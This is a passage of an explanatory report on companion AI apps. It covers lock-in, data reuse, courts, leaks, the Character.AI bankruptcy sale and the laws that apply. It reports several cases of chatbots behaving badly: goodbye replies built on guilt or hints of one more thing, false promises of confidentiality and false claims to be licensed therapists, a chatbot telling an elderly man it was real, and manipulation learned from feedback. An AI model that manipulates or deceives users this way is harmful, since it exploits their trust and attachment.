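| Plea not to leave | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

According to the abstract, these replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because people who got the neutral reply sent almost nothing; the most effective reply kept people for only about 80 extra seconds. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the other replies, but enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Among people who sent at least one more message, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many did so politely, including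 one who reassured the companion that it had "been more than enough".

The hint was the most effective tactic and the only one that didn't increase any of the four kinds of backlash the researchers measured. An operator that tested replies on its users and tracked both session length and cancellations would therefore tend to choose the hint, and users would have little reason to complain about it or even notice it.

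It is less clear whether anyone designed these replies on purpose, because the audit recorded only what the apps produced, and on some apps other users create the characters. A model that has learned from romantic fiction might produce a clingy goodbye without being instructed to keep people online. The audit found no such replies on Flourish, which suggests that an operator can avoid them.

The tactics also worked without any confiding. The apps used them after four exchanges with a stranger, and in another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. The researchers think guilt might work better on someone with a long history with the companion, but they didn't test this. Only 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of real chats included a goodbye, though longer chats were more likely to. An extra minute isn't dependence, but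 Denise says goodnight to Sam most nights, and a companion that always had one more thing to tell her could make the habit harder to limit.

### The cost of leaving

A customer who learns that a company is treating her badly can normally go elsewhere, and the company knows it. Economists call whatever she would lose by changing suppliers a switching cost. With a companion AI, much of that loss comes from what the user has confided.

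Suppose a new companion that knows nothing about Denise would be worth $15 a month to her and costs $10, which would leave her $5 better off. Sam knows about the wine, the debt and the hearing, and is worth $40 a month to her. If Sam's operator charges a price p, she gains 40 − p by staying. She stays as long as that is at least the $5 she could get elsewhere:

40 − p ≥ 15 − 10, so p ≤ 35.

Sam's operator can charge Denise up to $35, which is $25 more than its rival, even if the two products cost the same to run. It can do this because the information Denise supplied makes Sam worth more.

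The operator can benefit from Denise's attachment without charging her more. If it charges only $20, she will put up with another $15 worth of advertising, weaker privacy or goodbyes that pressure her to stay before she leaves. Her attachment also makes the information asymmetry worse in two ways. If she finds out how the operator uses her confidences, she can do less about it. And the operator can estimate how attached she is from how often she logs in and how she reacts to a price increase, while she doesn't know it has an estimate.

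The $35 limit assumes that Denise thinks only about this month, or expects the rival to raise its price too once it has learned about her. If she trusted the rival to stay at $10, she might accept a few dull months while it learned about her and then be far better off. Operators may also offer free months to win new users, expecting to earn the money back later. This gives users some of the profit in advance, but a person who installs an app the week her husband leaves is unlikely to work out what she will pay months later.

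Emotional dependence raises the limit further. Part of the $40 may be what Denise would pay to avoid the distress of losing Sam, and the operator can charge for that just as it can charge for good conversation. The participants who wanted their chatbot more while liking it less would be worth keeping to an operator even as the product got worse for them. Users can also lose a companion without leaving, because the operator can change it. When Replika removed erotic roleplay, users reported reactions resembling grief, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*.

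### Would portable memory help?

If Denise could take her history to another companion, the new one wouldn't have to start from nothing. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving a companion becomes psychologically harder once people have confided their struggles and coping routines, and that strong portability rights would make leaving easier. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls AI memory the most potent lock-in mechanism created so far.

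Both arguments lack data, and the trials give some reason to doubt them. Participants in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but its memory didn't make it more engaging or likeable. Perhaps they had little to lose after four weeks of short chats. Some of the Replika users whom Chiu and Foote interviewed worried about losing their conversations, which suggests that a long history matters more.

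In the example, suppose that $15 of the $25 difference between the two companions comes from the records Sam's operator holds on Denise, and $10 from her attachment to Sam. With her records, the rival would be worth $30 to her, and she would gain $20 by switching. Sam's operator could then charge at most $20. Portability would save her up to $15 a month even if she never switched, because she could credibly threaten to.

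For this to work, the file has to contain what the operator uses. Jarin and colleagues found that memory pages showed well under half of the stored facts the researchers could detect, so an export of visible memory alone would give the rival a poor copy. Adding the hidden profile would improve the copy but could spread mistakes. If Sam's operator had wrongly scored Denise as depressed, the score would be transferred to the next company unless she could see and remove it first.

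Moving memory to another system can also be technically difficult. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) points out that memory can't always simply be copied, and cites earlier work in which naive transfer between AI agents made them perform worse. Many systems search old chats using lists of numbers that won't match a different model's. The new operator would have to recompute them from the original text, so Denise would need her full transcripts, not just a summary.

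Exporting the transcripts creates a privacy problem because it copies them. Unless the first operator deletes its records, two companies have Denise's account of her drinking, and there is another copy on the laptop she downloaded it to. A useful right to move transcripts would have to include deletion that she could check, and the tests of deleted memories suggest that users can't check it now.

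Letting users move a companion's memory of them to another service would help the most dependent users least. A file that explains her divorce would help a lot if a user stays because she can't face explaining it again. But a user who stays because she loves her companion would also need the character, including its name, its manner and perhaps the model behind it. The operator may not want to release those, and on a service like Character.AI, another user may have written the character.

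## Who else gets to use what people confide?

Even if Denise never moves her history from Sam to another companion, other people can get hold of what she has confided. The operator can train a model on her chats, use them to choose advertisements, or let employees read them. A court can order the operator to hand them over, and a hacker can steal them. If the operator runs out of money, it can sell her chats with the rest of the business, as Character.AI is now trying to do.

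### Training a later model

The major operators train new models on consumers' chats by default, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026). Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, compared the rules for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as of February 2026, using the policies, help pages and settings screens that users can see. His comparison covers what the rules allow the companies to do, but not how often they do so, and it leaves out dedicated companion apps. Character.AI has disclosed that it also trains on users' chats, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026).

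Users can usually refuse, but the choice is often tied to another feature or setting. One of the five services makes people choose between keeping their chat history and limiting what the company does with it. If a Claude user agrees to training, Anthropic stores her chats for five years instead of 30 days, although she can still delete them sooner. On at least two services, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets the operator use the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. If Sam worked this way and Denise clicked thumbs-up on a kind reply about her sister, she would also let the operator use what she had said about the wine ten minutes earlier.

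A stranger is unlikely to learn about Denise through training. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it predicts the training text slightly better, and one sentence among billions usually changes very little. But models sometimes memorize specific passages. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text, including names and phone numbers. A diagnosis next to a full name and address would be riskier than a sentence about drinking most of a bottle of wine, which could be about anybody.

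### Employees and contractors

All five operators that Christakis studied reserve the right to have people read chats. Reviewers check chats for rule violations and grade replies so the company can improve its model. Only Gemini warns users about this on the chat screen, telling them not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google can keep a reviewed chat for up to three years after the user deletes it. One company can keep safety scores, which are labels that software gives to chats it flags as worrying, for seven years.

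All the operators promise in some form not to sell users' data, and Christakis considers these promises genuine. The operators also share chats with outside vendors, who may use them only for the operator's work. Users typically can't find out who these vendors are. A contractor Denise has never heard of could read about her custody hearing without the operator breaking its promise.

There are good reasons to let people read some chats. A person can tell a threat from a line of fiction better than a crude filter can, and a user in danger may need help. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, it sends the chat to a small team, which can refer an imminent threat to the police. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm to them.

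People confide in a chatbot partly because they think nobody will act on what they say. One respondent to Elon University's survey, who wouldn't tell a therapist about considering suicide, knew roughly what the therapist would do. Users have a much harder time finding out what makes an operator's software send a chat to a reviewer, or what the reviewer does next. Christakis recommends notifying users, where feasible, when a chat goes to a reviewer. He also proposes a "Sealed Mode" that would bar the use of sensitive conversations for training or advertising and minimize human access to them.

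### Choosing advertisements

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It shows them to adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, but not to Plus or Pro subscribers.

Published accounts conflict on whether past chats affect which ads appear. Christakis found that OpenAI personalizes ads by default and, if memory is on, draws on past chats and saved memories. Pogorelec reported in August, in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026), that past chats and memories affect ads only if the user opts in. The two accounts most likely describe different regions. Christakis was writing about the US test. Pogorelec doesn't name a region, but her description closely matches OpenAI's privacy policy for the European Union, which Cornelißen examined the same week in *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026).

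| Region and setting | What OpenAI uses to choose ads |
|---|---|
| US, default setting, February 2026 | Past chats and saved memories, if memory is on |
| EU, user has consented, August 2026 | Past chats, account details, use of ChatGPT and earlier ads viewed or clicked |
| EU, user has not consented, August 2026 | The current chat, location, time of day and type of device |

So an American who never opens the settings page is in roughly the same position as a European who has agreed to personalized ads. The European policy also mentions a free version without ads but with "additional restrictions", which OpenAI hasn't explained.

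Declining ad personalization helps less with a confidant than with a search engine. If Denise used ChatGPT as her companion and had declined personalization, writing about her credit cards tonight would still be enough to bring up an ad for a loan. Declining would only stop what she confessed last month from affecting the ads she sees while asking for a recipe.

OpenAI says that advertisers get totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never see chats or memories. But if a lender pays to reach people who are discussing debt and Denise clicks on its ad, the lender can guess why she came to its website. If she then fills in a form, the lender also has her name. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI also receives data from advertisers and data partners, including what people have bought.

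OpenAI also says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If that is true, its ads are much less worrying than the chatbots in the book experiment, which talked down unsponsored books. A user can't check the claim from one answer, but outsiders can partly test it by comparing many.

In October 2025, Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to select posts and ads on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram. Meta gave the example that someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. People could opt out only by not using the assistant. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

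Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects to choose ads, but its list did not include debt. The rule would probably cover what Denise said about her drinking, if Meta's software recognized that as a health matter, but not her $19,000 debt, the secret a lender would pay most to know. Ads on Instagram are also easier for other people to see. Denise's sister might notice several ads for debt relief while looking at a photo on Denise's phone.

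Christakis found that the other assistants in his comparison presented themselves as ad-free, but he thinks this may not last as the companies come under more pressure to earn money.

### Courts and police

Denise is hiding her drinking from the court that will decide on custody, and her husband's lawyer would like to know about it. Before a hearing, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, so the lawyer could ask Denise for her chats without going to Sam's operator. She could get into serious trouble if she deleted them after he asked.

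If Denise had told a therapist instead, she might be able to refuse to disclose what she said. A legal privilege lets someone withhold certain confidential communications even when they are relevant to a case. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognized a privilege for psychotherapy in federal courts, reasoning that people won't speak frankly to a therapist if a court can make the therapist repeat it. States have their own versions, with exceptions that can matter in custody disputes. Sam isn't a licensed therapist, so Denise would have to persuade a judge to extend the privilege to software.

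Two rulings from February 2026 suggest how judges may think about this, although both concerned legal preparation, not emotional support. In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman charged with fraud had used Claude to work through his defense. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that the government could use the resulting documents. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the defendant couldn't expect confidentiality from a service whose privacy policy allowed Anthropic to train on his chats and disclose them to the authorities. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan let a woman who was representing herself keep her ChatGPT material private. He relied on a rule that protects preparation for a lawsuit, and found that she hadn't given up this protection by using ChatGPT, because that isn't the same as telling her opponent.

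Neither ruling helps Denise much. Her midnight messages about wine weren't preparation for the hearing, so the reasoning in *Warner* doesn't apply to them. The reasoning in *Heppner* is worse for her. If an operator's right to reuse chats means the chats were never confidential, the policy she tapped through in January could weaken her position in court. Some people have proposed a new privilege for AI chats, but a judge deciding where a child should live has good reason to want to know how much a parent drinks.

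A court can also obtain the chats of people who have nothing to do with a case. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI stopped keeping new chats under this order in late September. In November, Wang ordered the company to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost none of the chats were relevant, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

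The lawyers had to keep the chats confidential, and they were looking for newspaper articles in them rather than private details such as affairs or illnesses. A random sample of separate conversations also reveals less about each person than a full history would. But removing a name doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because language models can work out where someone lives from a remark about traffic. For several months, users also had no way to make OpenAI erase the chats they had deleted.

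Police and prosecutors also use chats. In October 2025, federal prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that grew into the deadly Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. They cited an image of a burning city that he had made with ChatGPT months earlier, and a question he had typed about whether someone is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. For years, people have been convicted based on their web searches, but a chat can reveal more because the chatbot asks follow-up questions and people explain themselves.

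### Leaks

Hackers and careless engineers have already exposed chats from companion apps. In September 2024, someone stole 1.9 million email addresses from Muah.AI, which let users create AI sexual partners, along with the descriptions people had written of the characters they wanted. Some descriptions involved the abuse of children. Some addresses contained the user's real name, so anyone with the file could connect those users to what they had written.

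In 2025, researchers at Cybernews found that the company behind two other companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server open to anyone who could find it. The server exposed 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 people. It also held IP addresses and device identifiers, which someone could match against other leaked data, but no names or email addresses.

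False names, which some users give, would have protected people more at Chattee than at Muah.AI, where an email address was enough to identify someone. The harm from a breach also depends on how much the operator has kept. If Sam's operator deleted everything after 30 days, a thief who broke in this fall would get one month of Denise's messages. If it has kept everything since January, the thief would also get her messages about the wine, the debt and the custody hearing, including anything she said in March and has since forgotten.

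### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). At least seven families had sued over suicides or mental health harms that they blamed on its chatbots. Chapter 11 let the company keep operating while a judge supervised the sale of nearly everything it owned, including its users' chats.

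Character.AI's chatbots had told people that their conversations would stay private. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes an October 27 court filing by the US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies. The filing quoted a chatbot that, when asked whether conversations were private, called itself a confidential space and added, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." Two weeks earlier, 39 states and the District of Columbia had given the court another example, which Jones quotes. A character posing as a therapist told researchers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

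In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups asked for an investigation of Character.AI and Meta because "therapy bots" on both services falsely claimed to be licensed and to keep conversations confidential. A model playing a therapist tends to generate what a therapist would say, and therapists promise confidentiality. That promise isn't based on the operator's actual policy unless the operator designs the bot that way. But the user sees only the promise, which is the assurance a sensible person would ask for before confiding.

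Character.AI had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to the Illinois Attorney General. The US Trustee called the company's written policy "ambiguous" because it also allowed the company to transfer personal information if somebody bought the business. Character.AI had updated the policy on July 1, when it was already looking for a buyer. The Trustee wanted the company to show what earlier versions had allowed and how it had told users about the changes, since somebody who joined in 2024 may have agreed to different terms.

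### The ombudsman and the first bidder

The US Trustee and the states asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises a bankruptcy judge on what personal data a company may sell and on what terms. The company argued that its policy already permitted the transfer. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), citing the legal news service MLex, reports that on October 30 Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one. A few days later he moved to overrule about 40 states' objections to the auction rules, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026).

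He later ordered the appointment, and on November 18 the Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist. Nguyen (2026) announced the appointment for the Oregon Department of Justice in *Keeping Kids Safe*, describing Thomson as an independent watchdog for users. Thomson can advise the judge but can't block the sale herself, and she had less than three weeks before the hearing.

Users had even less time. The company published the auction rules on its blog on November 5, in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Anyone who objected to the sale had to file in writing with the court in Wilmington by the afternoon of November 18. On November 14, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the app and the chats, at $10 million. It filed the signed 60-page contract two days before the deadline, so users had two days to find out what the buyer would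 be allowed to do and file an objection.

The sale contract contained few promises to users. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that Character.AI gave the buyer assurances about user consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, which expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that. The contract also required a court order that would let the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", protect the buyer from claims over past conversations and impose no duties the buyer hadn't accepted.

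Nobody outside the deal knew who was behind the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, which had existed for one day when Character.AI picked it. On November 19, Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the name of the buyer's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The states complained that Character.AI had also told bidders things about its safety failures and legal risks that it hadn't told the court, the states or the users whose chats were for sale.

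By late November, 42 attorneys general were asking the judge to reject the terms. They pointed out that the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data without telling anyone. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats, other sensitive data, and the models trained on such data. As precedent, they cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", according to EPIC's *AI Weekly*.

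A bankruptcy judge can restrict what a buyer does with personal data. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a nonprofit led by its co-founder bought it after promising to honor the existing privacy policies. But that buyer had agreed to do so, and the opening contract for Character.AI contained no such promise.

### The auction and the company's reply

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 after raising its bid to over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. According to The News International, Smirks and Pangs is backed by an investment fund called Octave Fund I. Disney won a separate $20 million license to some of Character.AI's technology. The license doesn't cover the app or the chats.

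In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, Character.ai wrote that the deal is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the buyer will keep running the platform for its users. It also said the buyer is committed to maintaining its privacy standards and won't get any under-18 accounts.

Much of this reply is reasonable, since a companion that lost all its users' chats would be nearly worthless to them. Selling a working service is also different from selling records alone. Smalley mentions that Google has offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to train models. The airline's employees would get nothing from that deal, whereas Character.AI's users would at least keep their characters.

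The reply works less well for people who have stopped using the app. According to the US Trustee's filing, Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide, but the sale originally covered more than 21 million accounts in the United States alone. Excluding the 2.1 million minors' accounts leaves about 19 million. Some people have several accounts, but millions of these probably belong to adults who no longer use them. The buyer doesn't need their chats to keep the service running. It could wait to ask them until they log in again, or delete the chats if they never do.

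Excluding minors' accounts is a real concession, made after Hong and others had reported that those chats were for sale. But it depends on the age in the company's records, so it would miss a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20. It may also miss people who have since turned 18. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats in 2025, as Giella notes, so much of what teenagers confided dates from before then. A user who was 17 at the time is now an adult whose chats may still be in the account. The attorneys general had asked the court to protect chats that users created as minors, which would cover that person.

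The sale also includes the company's AI models, and excluding an account from the sale doesn't remove what a model learned from it. According to Jones, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it has records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are good enough, the ombudsman could use them to identify which models were trained on children's chats.

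The buyer's finances are another reason to want its promises in writing. If Character.AI keeps losing money at the same rate, its losses over about three months will equal the cash the buyer is paying for it. The new owner will have to cut costs or find more revenue, and it will have years of intimate conversations that could help it choose ads or train models it can sell. It may not use them in either way, but a user would find it hard to enforce a general commitment to high standards in a press release.

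Judge Shannon will consider the sale on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete it around December 31. He could make the buyer follow the old privacy policy, honor deletion requests and ask before using chats for anything new. If the final contract still lets the buyer refuse duties it hasn't accepted, the buyer could withdraw, and the company would turn to its backup bidder, Immersive Holdings. If both withdrew, the app might close and its users would lose their companions. The judge therefore has to weigh the privacy of people who confided in the characters against the wish of many of them to keep talking to those characters.

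An adult who doesn't want Smirks and Pangs to have her chats can delete her account before the sale closes. But she would lose the character and have to trust a bankrupt company to delete everything.

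## What does existing law require?

Denise's rights over what she has told Sam depend on where she lives. In Italy, she could demand a copy of her chats, and a regulator could fine Sam's operator for using them without a valid legal basis. In New York, the state's companion law would require the operator to remind her regularly of something she already knows, that Sam isn't human.

The laws that apply to companion AI deal with five problems. People may not know they are talking to an AI, and they may be unable to see or delete what the operator stores. The operator may manipulate them or use their confidences for other purposes. A conversation may also encourage self-harm.

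Europe relies mainly on two broad laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the newer AI Act. The United States has no national privacy law like the GDPR, so most rules come from the states. Connecticut recently joined New York, California, Washington, Oregon, Nebraska, Idaho, Iowa and Georgia in regulating companion chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Utah has a narrower law for mental health chatbots.

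| | Told it is an AI | See and delete data | Limits on use | Limits on manipulation | Self-harm protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No | Yes | Yes | Indirect | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | No | Severe cases | No |
| New York | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| California, SB 243 | If users might be misled | No | No | No | Yes |
| California, Adam's Law (children) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
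| Utah (mental health chatbots) | Yes | No | Sale, sharing and ads | Ads only | No |
| Connecticut, SB 5 (adults) | If users might be misled | No | No | No | Yes |

For adults, the companion laws of New York, California and Connecticut address the first and last problems. They barely regulate what an operator does with what users confide, although general privacy laws cover some of this.

### Reminders that the companion is an AI

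New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires a notice when a conversation begins, though no more than once a day, and another every three hours if the conversation continues. The law applies to systems that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Memory is therefore part of how the law defines a companion, but the law doesn't limit what the operator stores.

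California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Connecticut's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), sets a similar condition and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It lets operators keep the notice on screen or repeat it every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be human. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to inform people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

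These rules can cover ChatGPT as well as Replika. California's definition depends on what a system can do. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that it therefore probably includes some general assistants that remember users and can meet their social needs. The limits of this coverage are unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that it may be a matter of interpretation whether a customer's repeated conversations with a chatbot amount to a sustained relationship.

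A notice that a chatbot is an AI prevents one serious kind of deception. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems who set out to meet a Meta chatbot after it had repeatedly told him it was real. He fell on the way and died. But most people who confide in a companion know it is an AI. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) points out that users form emotional bonds anyway, and calls for openness about how companies train chatbots and about the risks.

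The notice might even encourage people to confide. In the 2014 experiment with an animated interviewer, people who thought a computer was in control were less afraid of disclosing. The message "Sam is not a person" is true, but Denise would learn more from one that told her the operator's employees may be able to read the chat.

### Suicide and self-harm

Under SB 243, an operator can't offer a companion in California without a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must refer them to a crisis service. The operator must publish the protocol's details and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. These reports can't include personal information.

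New York requires a similar protocol. Connecticut's protocol must also detect signs of imminent violence. If someone expresses such a risk again after a first referral, the companion must refer them to mental health services in a way that follows clinical best practice.

The laws differ in who can enforce them. Someone injured by a violation of California's SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Connecticut's rules for adults also leave enforcement to the attorney general and rule out private suits. Families have also sued under older product liability and wrongful death laws. Google and Character.AI settled one such case in January 2026, according to Browning.

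These protocols require a referral but don't require the operator to report an adult to anyone. Under these laws, the respondent in Elon University's survey who wouldn't tell a therapist about suicidal thoughts could still tell a chatbot and would get a crisis number.

### Seeing and deleting the record

The GDPR gives people in the EU the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, along with an explanation of why the company uses it, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. The company must answer within one month, but can take two more for complex requests. Luka, which operates Replika, missed even the extended deadline when the researcher mentioned earlier asked for his data.

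People can also have their data erased in many circumstances, for instance when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping it. The company can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim. What erasure requires is less clear when the company has already trained a model on the data. European data protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so regulators have to examine each case.

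California's general privacy law gives its residents similar rights to see and delete data held by larger companies. Jarin and colleagues found that a chatbot could produce facts that were missing from its memory page, and neither law solves this problem. Denise could get a file from Sam's operator but would have no independent way to tell whether it was complete.

### Limits on use

Under the GDPR, an operator needs a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data. One basis is that it needs the data to provide the service. Remembering the custody hearing so that Sam can ask about it would probably qualify, but using it to choose a loan advertisement wouldn't.

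A companion app will usually need explicit consent to use special categories of data, such as data about health or sex life. These stricter rules, like Meta's advertising rule, would probably cover Denise's drinking but not her debt.

In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka €5 million under the GDPR over its companion AI, Replika. Browning reports that the Garante found Luka had no appropriate legal basis for processing people's data and hadn't obtained valid, informed consent. Its privacy notices didn't make clear what data it collected, why, or who received it. Luka also had too few safeguards for psychological data and no way to verify ages, although it said Replika was for adults.

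The Garante also ordered Luka to give Italian users an updated privacy policy and a simple way to exercise their rights. These orders address the hidden information directly, but the case took more than two years from the Garante's first concerns in February 2023. Enforcement can also upset the people it is meant to protect. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that regulatory pressure led Replika to restrict its romantic features that same month, the change that left some users grieving.

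SB 243 has no comparable limits. An operator could follow every rule in it, show Denise a crisis number whenever she needed one, and still use her confession about the wine to choose advertisements. California's general privacy law would let her object to some of this, including the sale of her data. But it doesn't treat data as sold when a buyer takes over the business that holds it, including in bankruptcy, so the right to object probably wouldn't stop the transfer that Character.AI has asked a court to approve.

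Utah comes closer to stopping operators from exploiting what users confide. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling users' messages or sharing them with third parties, with narrow exceptions for health information. Suppliers also can't use what people write to decide which products to advertise to them or how to present an ad. The state's consumer protection division can fine suppliers up to $2,500 per violation.

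The chapter has two important gaps. Its advertising rules exempt ads for the chatbot itself, so a supplier can use someone's messages to decide when to offer them an upgrade. Persuasion researchers have hardly studied this kind of timing. The chapter also doesn't stop a supplier from training its own models on users' messages.

Utah's law probably wouldn't help Denise. It covers chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, but only if the operator says they help with mental health or a reasonable person would think they do. Denise has told Sam the kinds of things she might tell a therapist, but Sam's operator presents it as a friend, and the law's protection depends more on how the operator presents the product than on what she confides.

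The US medical privacy law HIPAA doesn't usually cover companion apps either, because it applies mainly to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is broader. It requires a company to get consent before it collects or shares health data for anything beyond the service the person asked for, and it lets people sue. It could protect Denise's confession more than the laws written specifically for companion apps.

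### Stronger rules for children

California has gone further for children with Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill.

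Most of SB 1119's duties begin in July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators can't sell what they learn from children's chats or use it to target ads at the children. They can use it only as needed to provide the service, keep people safe or meet legal obligations. They may still choose ads based on a product the child shows interest in during the current session, but they can't use that interest to build a profile.

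Long-term memory will be off by default, and only a parent can turn it on. A child will be able to chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the limits. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from:

- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering the child excessively
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
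- asking for purchases to keep the relationship going
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship

The list includes several tactics that researchers have found in companion apps, and a prosecutor can enforce it without proving harm. Penalties run up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

Families have narrower rights. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over the crisis rules, the default settings and the list above, but not over the sale of their data. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. If an operator sells what a child confided, the family would need a prosecutor to take up the case under this law.

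For an imminent threat of self-harm, the statute lets the operator either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. This choice could protect a teenager who is confiding about a parent. If the operator learns that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must try to notify a parent. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, which leaves out the crisis line option.

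When Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, it removes SB 243's rules for minors, including break reminders every three hours. Its replacement rules don't start until July 1, so there seems to be a six-month gap in which California has neither set of rules.

An operator has to find out each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. App stores and operating systems will send an age range to many apps. On the web, California's proposed rules would accept facial analysis or government identification, but not a self-reported age, according to Eichen and Leong. An adult who uses a false name to protect herself might then have to show the operator her face or her ID. The proposal also allows cryptographic methods that confirm someone is an adult and reveal nothing else, which would avoid most of this problem.

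If Sam's operator chose not to check ages, Denise would also get the children's protections. She would have better privacy, but Sam would no longer remember her by default.

### Manipulating adults

The AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2, 2025. Suppose Sam pushes Denise into a bad loan. To establish a violation, a regulator would have to find that:

1. the system used a manipulative, deceptive or subliminal technique
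2. the technique appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision
3. she made a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made
4. this caused her or someone else significant harm, or was reasonably likely to

A ruinous loan might meet the last condition. A companion that hints that it has one more thing to say when users try to leave probably wouldn't, since each hint delays them by only a minute or so. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that harm can build up over time, but Teo and colleagues argue that companies and regulators have little guidance on how to judge it. They also point out that a model can learn manipulative behavior from human feedback without anyone intending it, which laws written for deliberate tricks don't handle well.

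A separate rule bans exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Denise's debts might count as an economic situation, but her attachment to Sam isn't on the list.

The AI Act also has rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as someone's face or voice. A system that works out that Denise is depressed using only the words in her messages falls outside this definition, even if it is more accurate than one that analyzes her face or voice.

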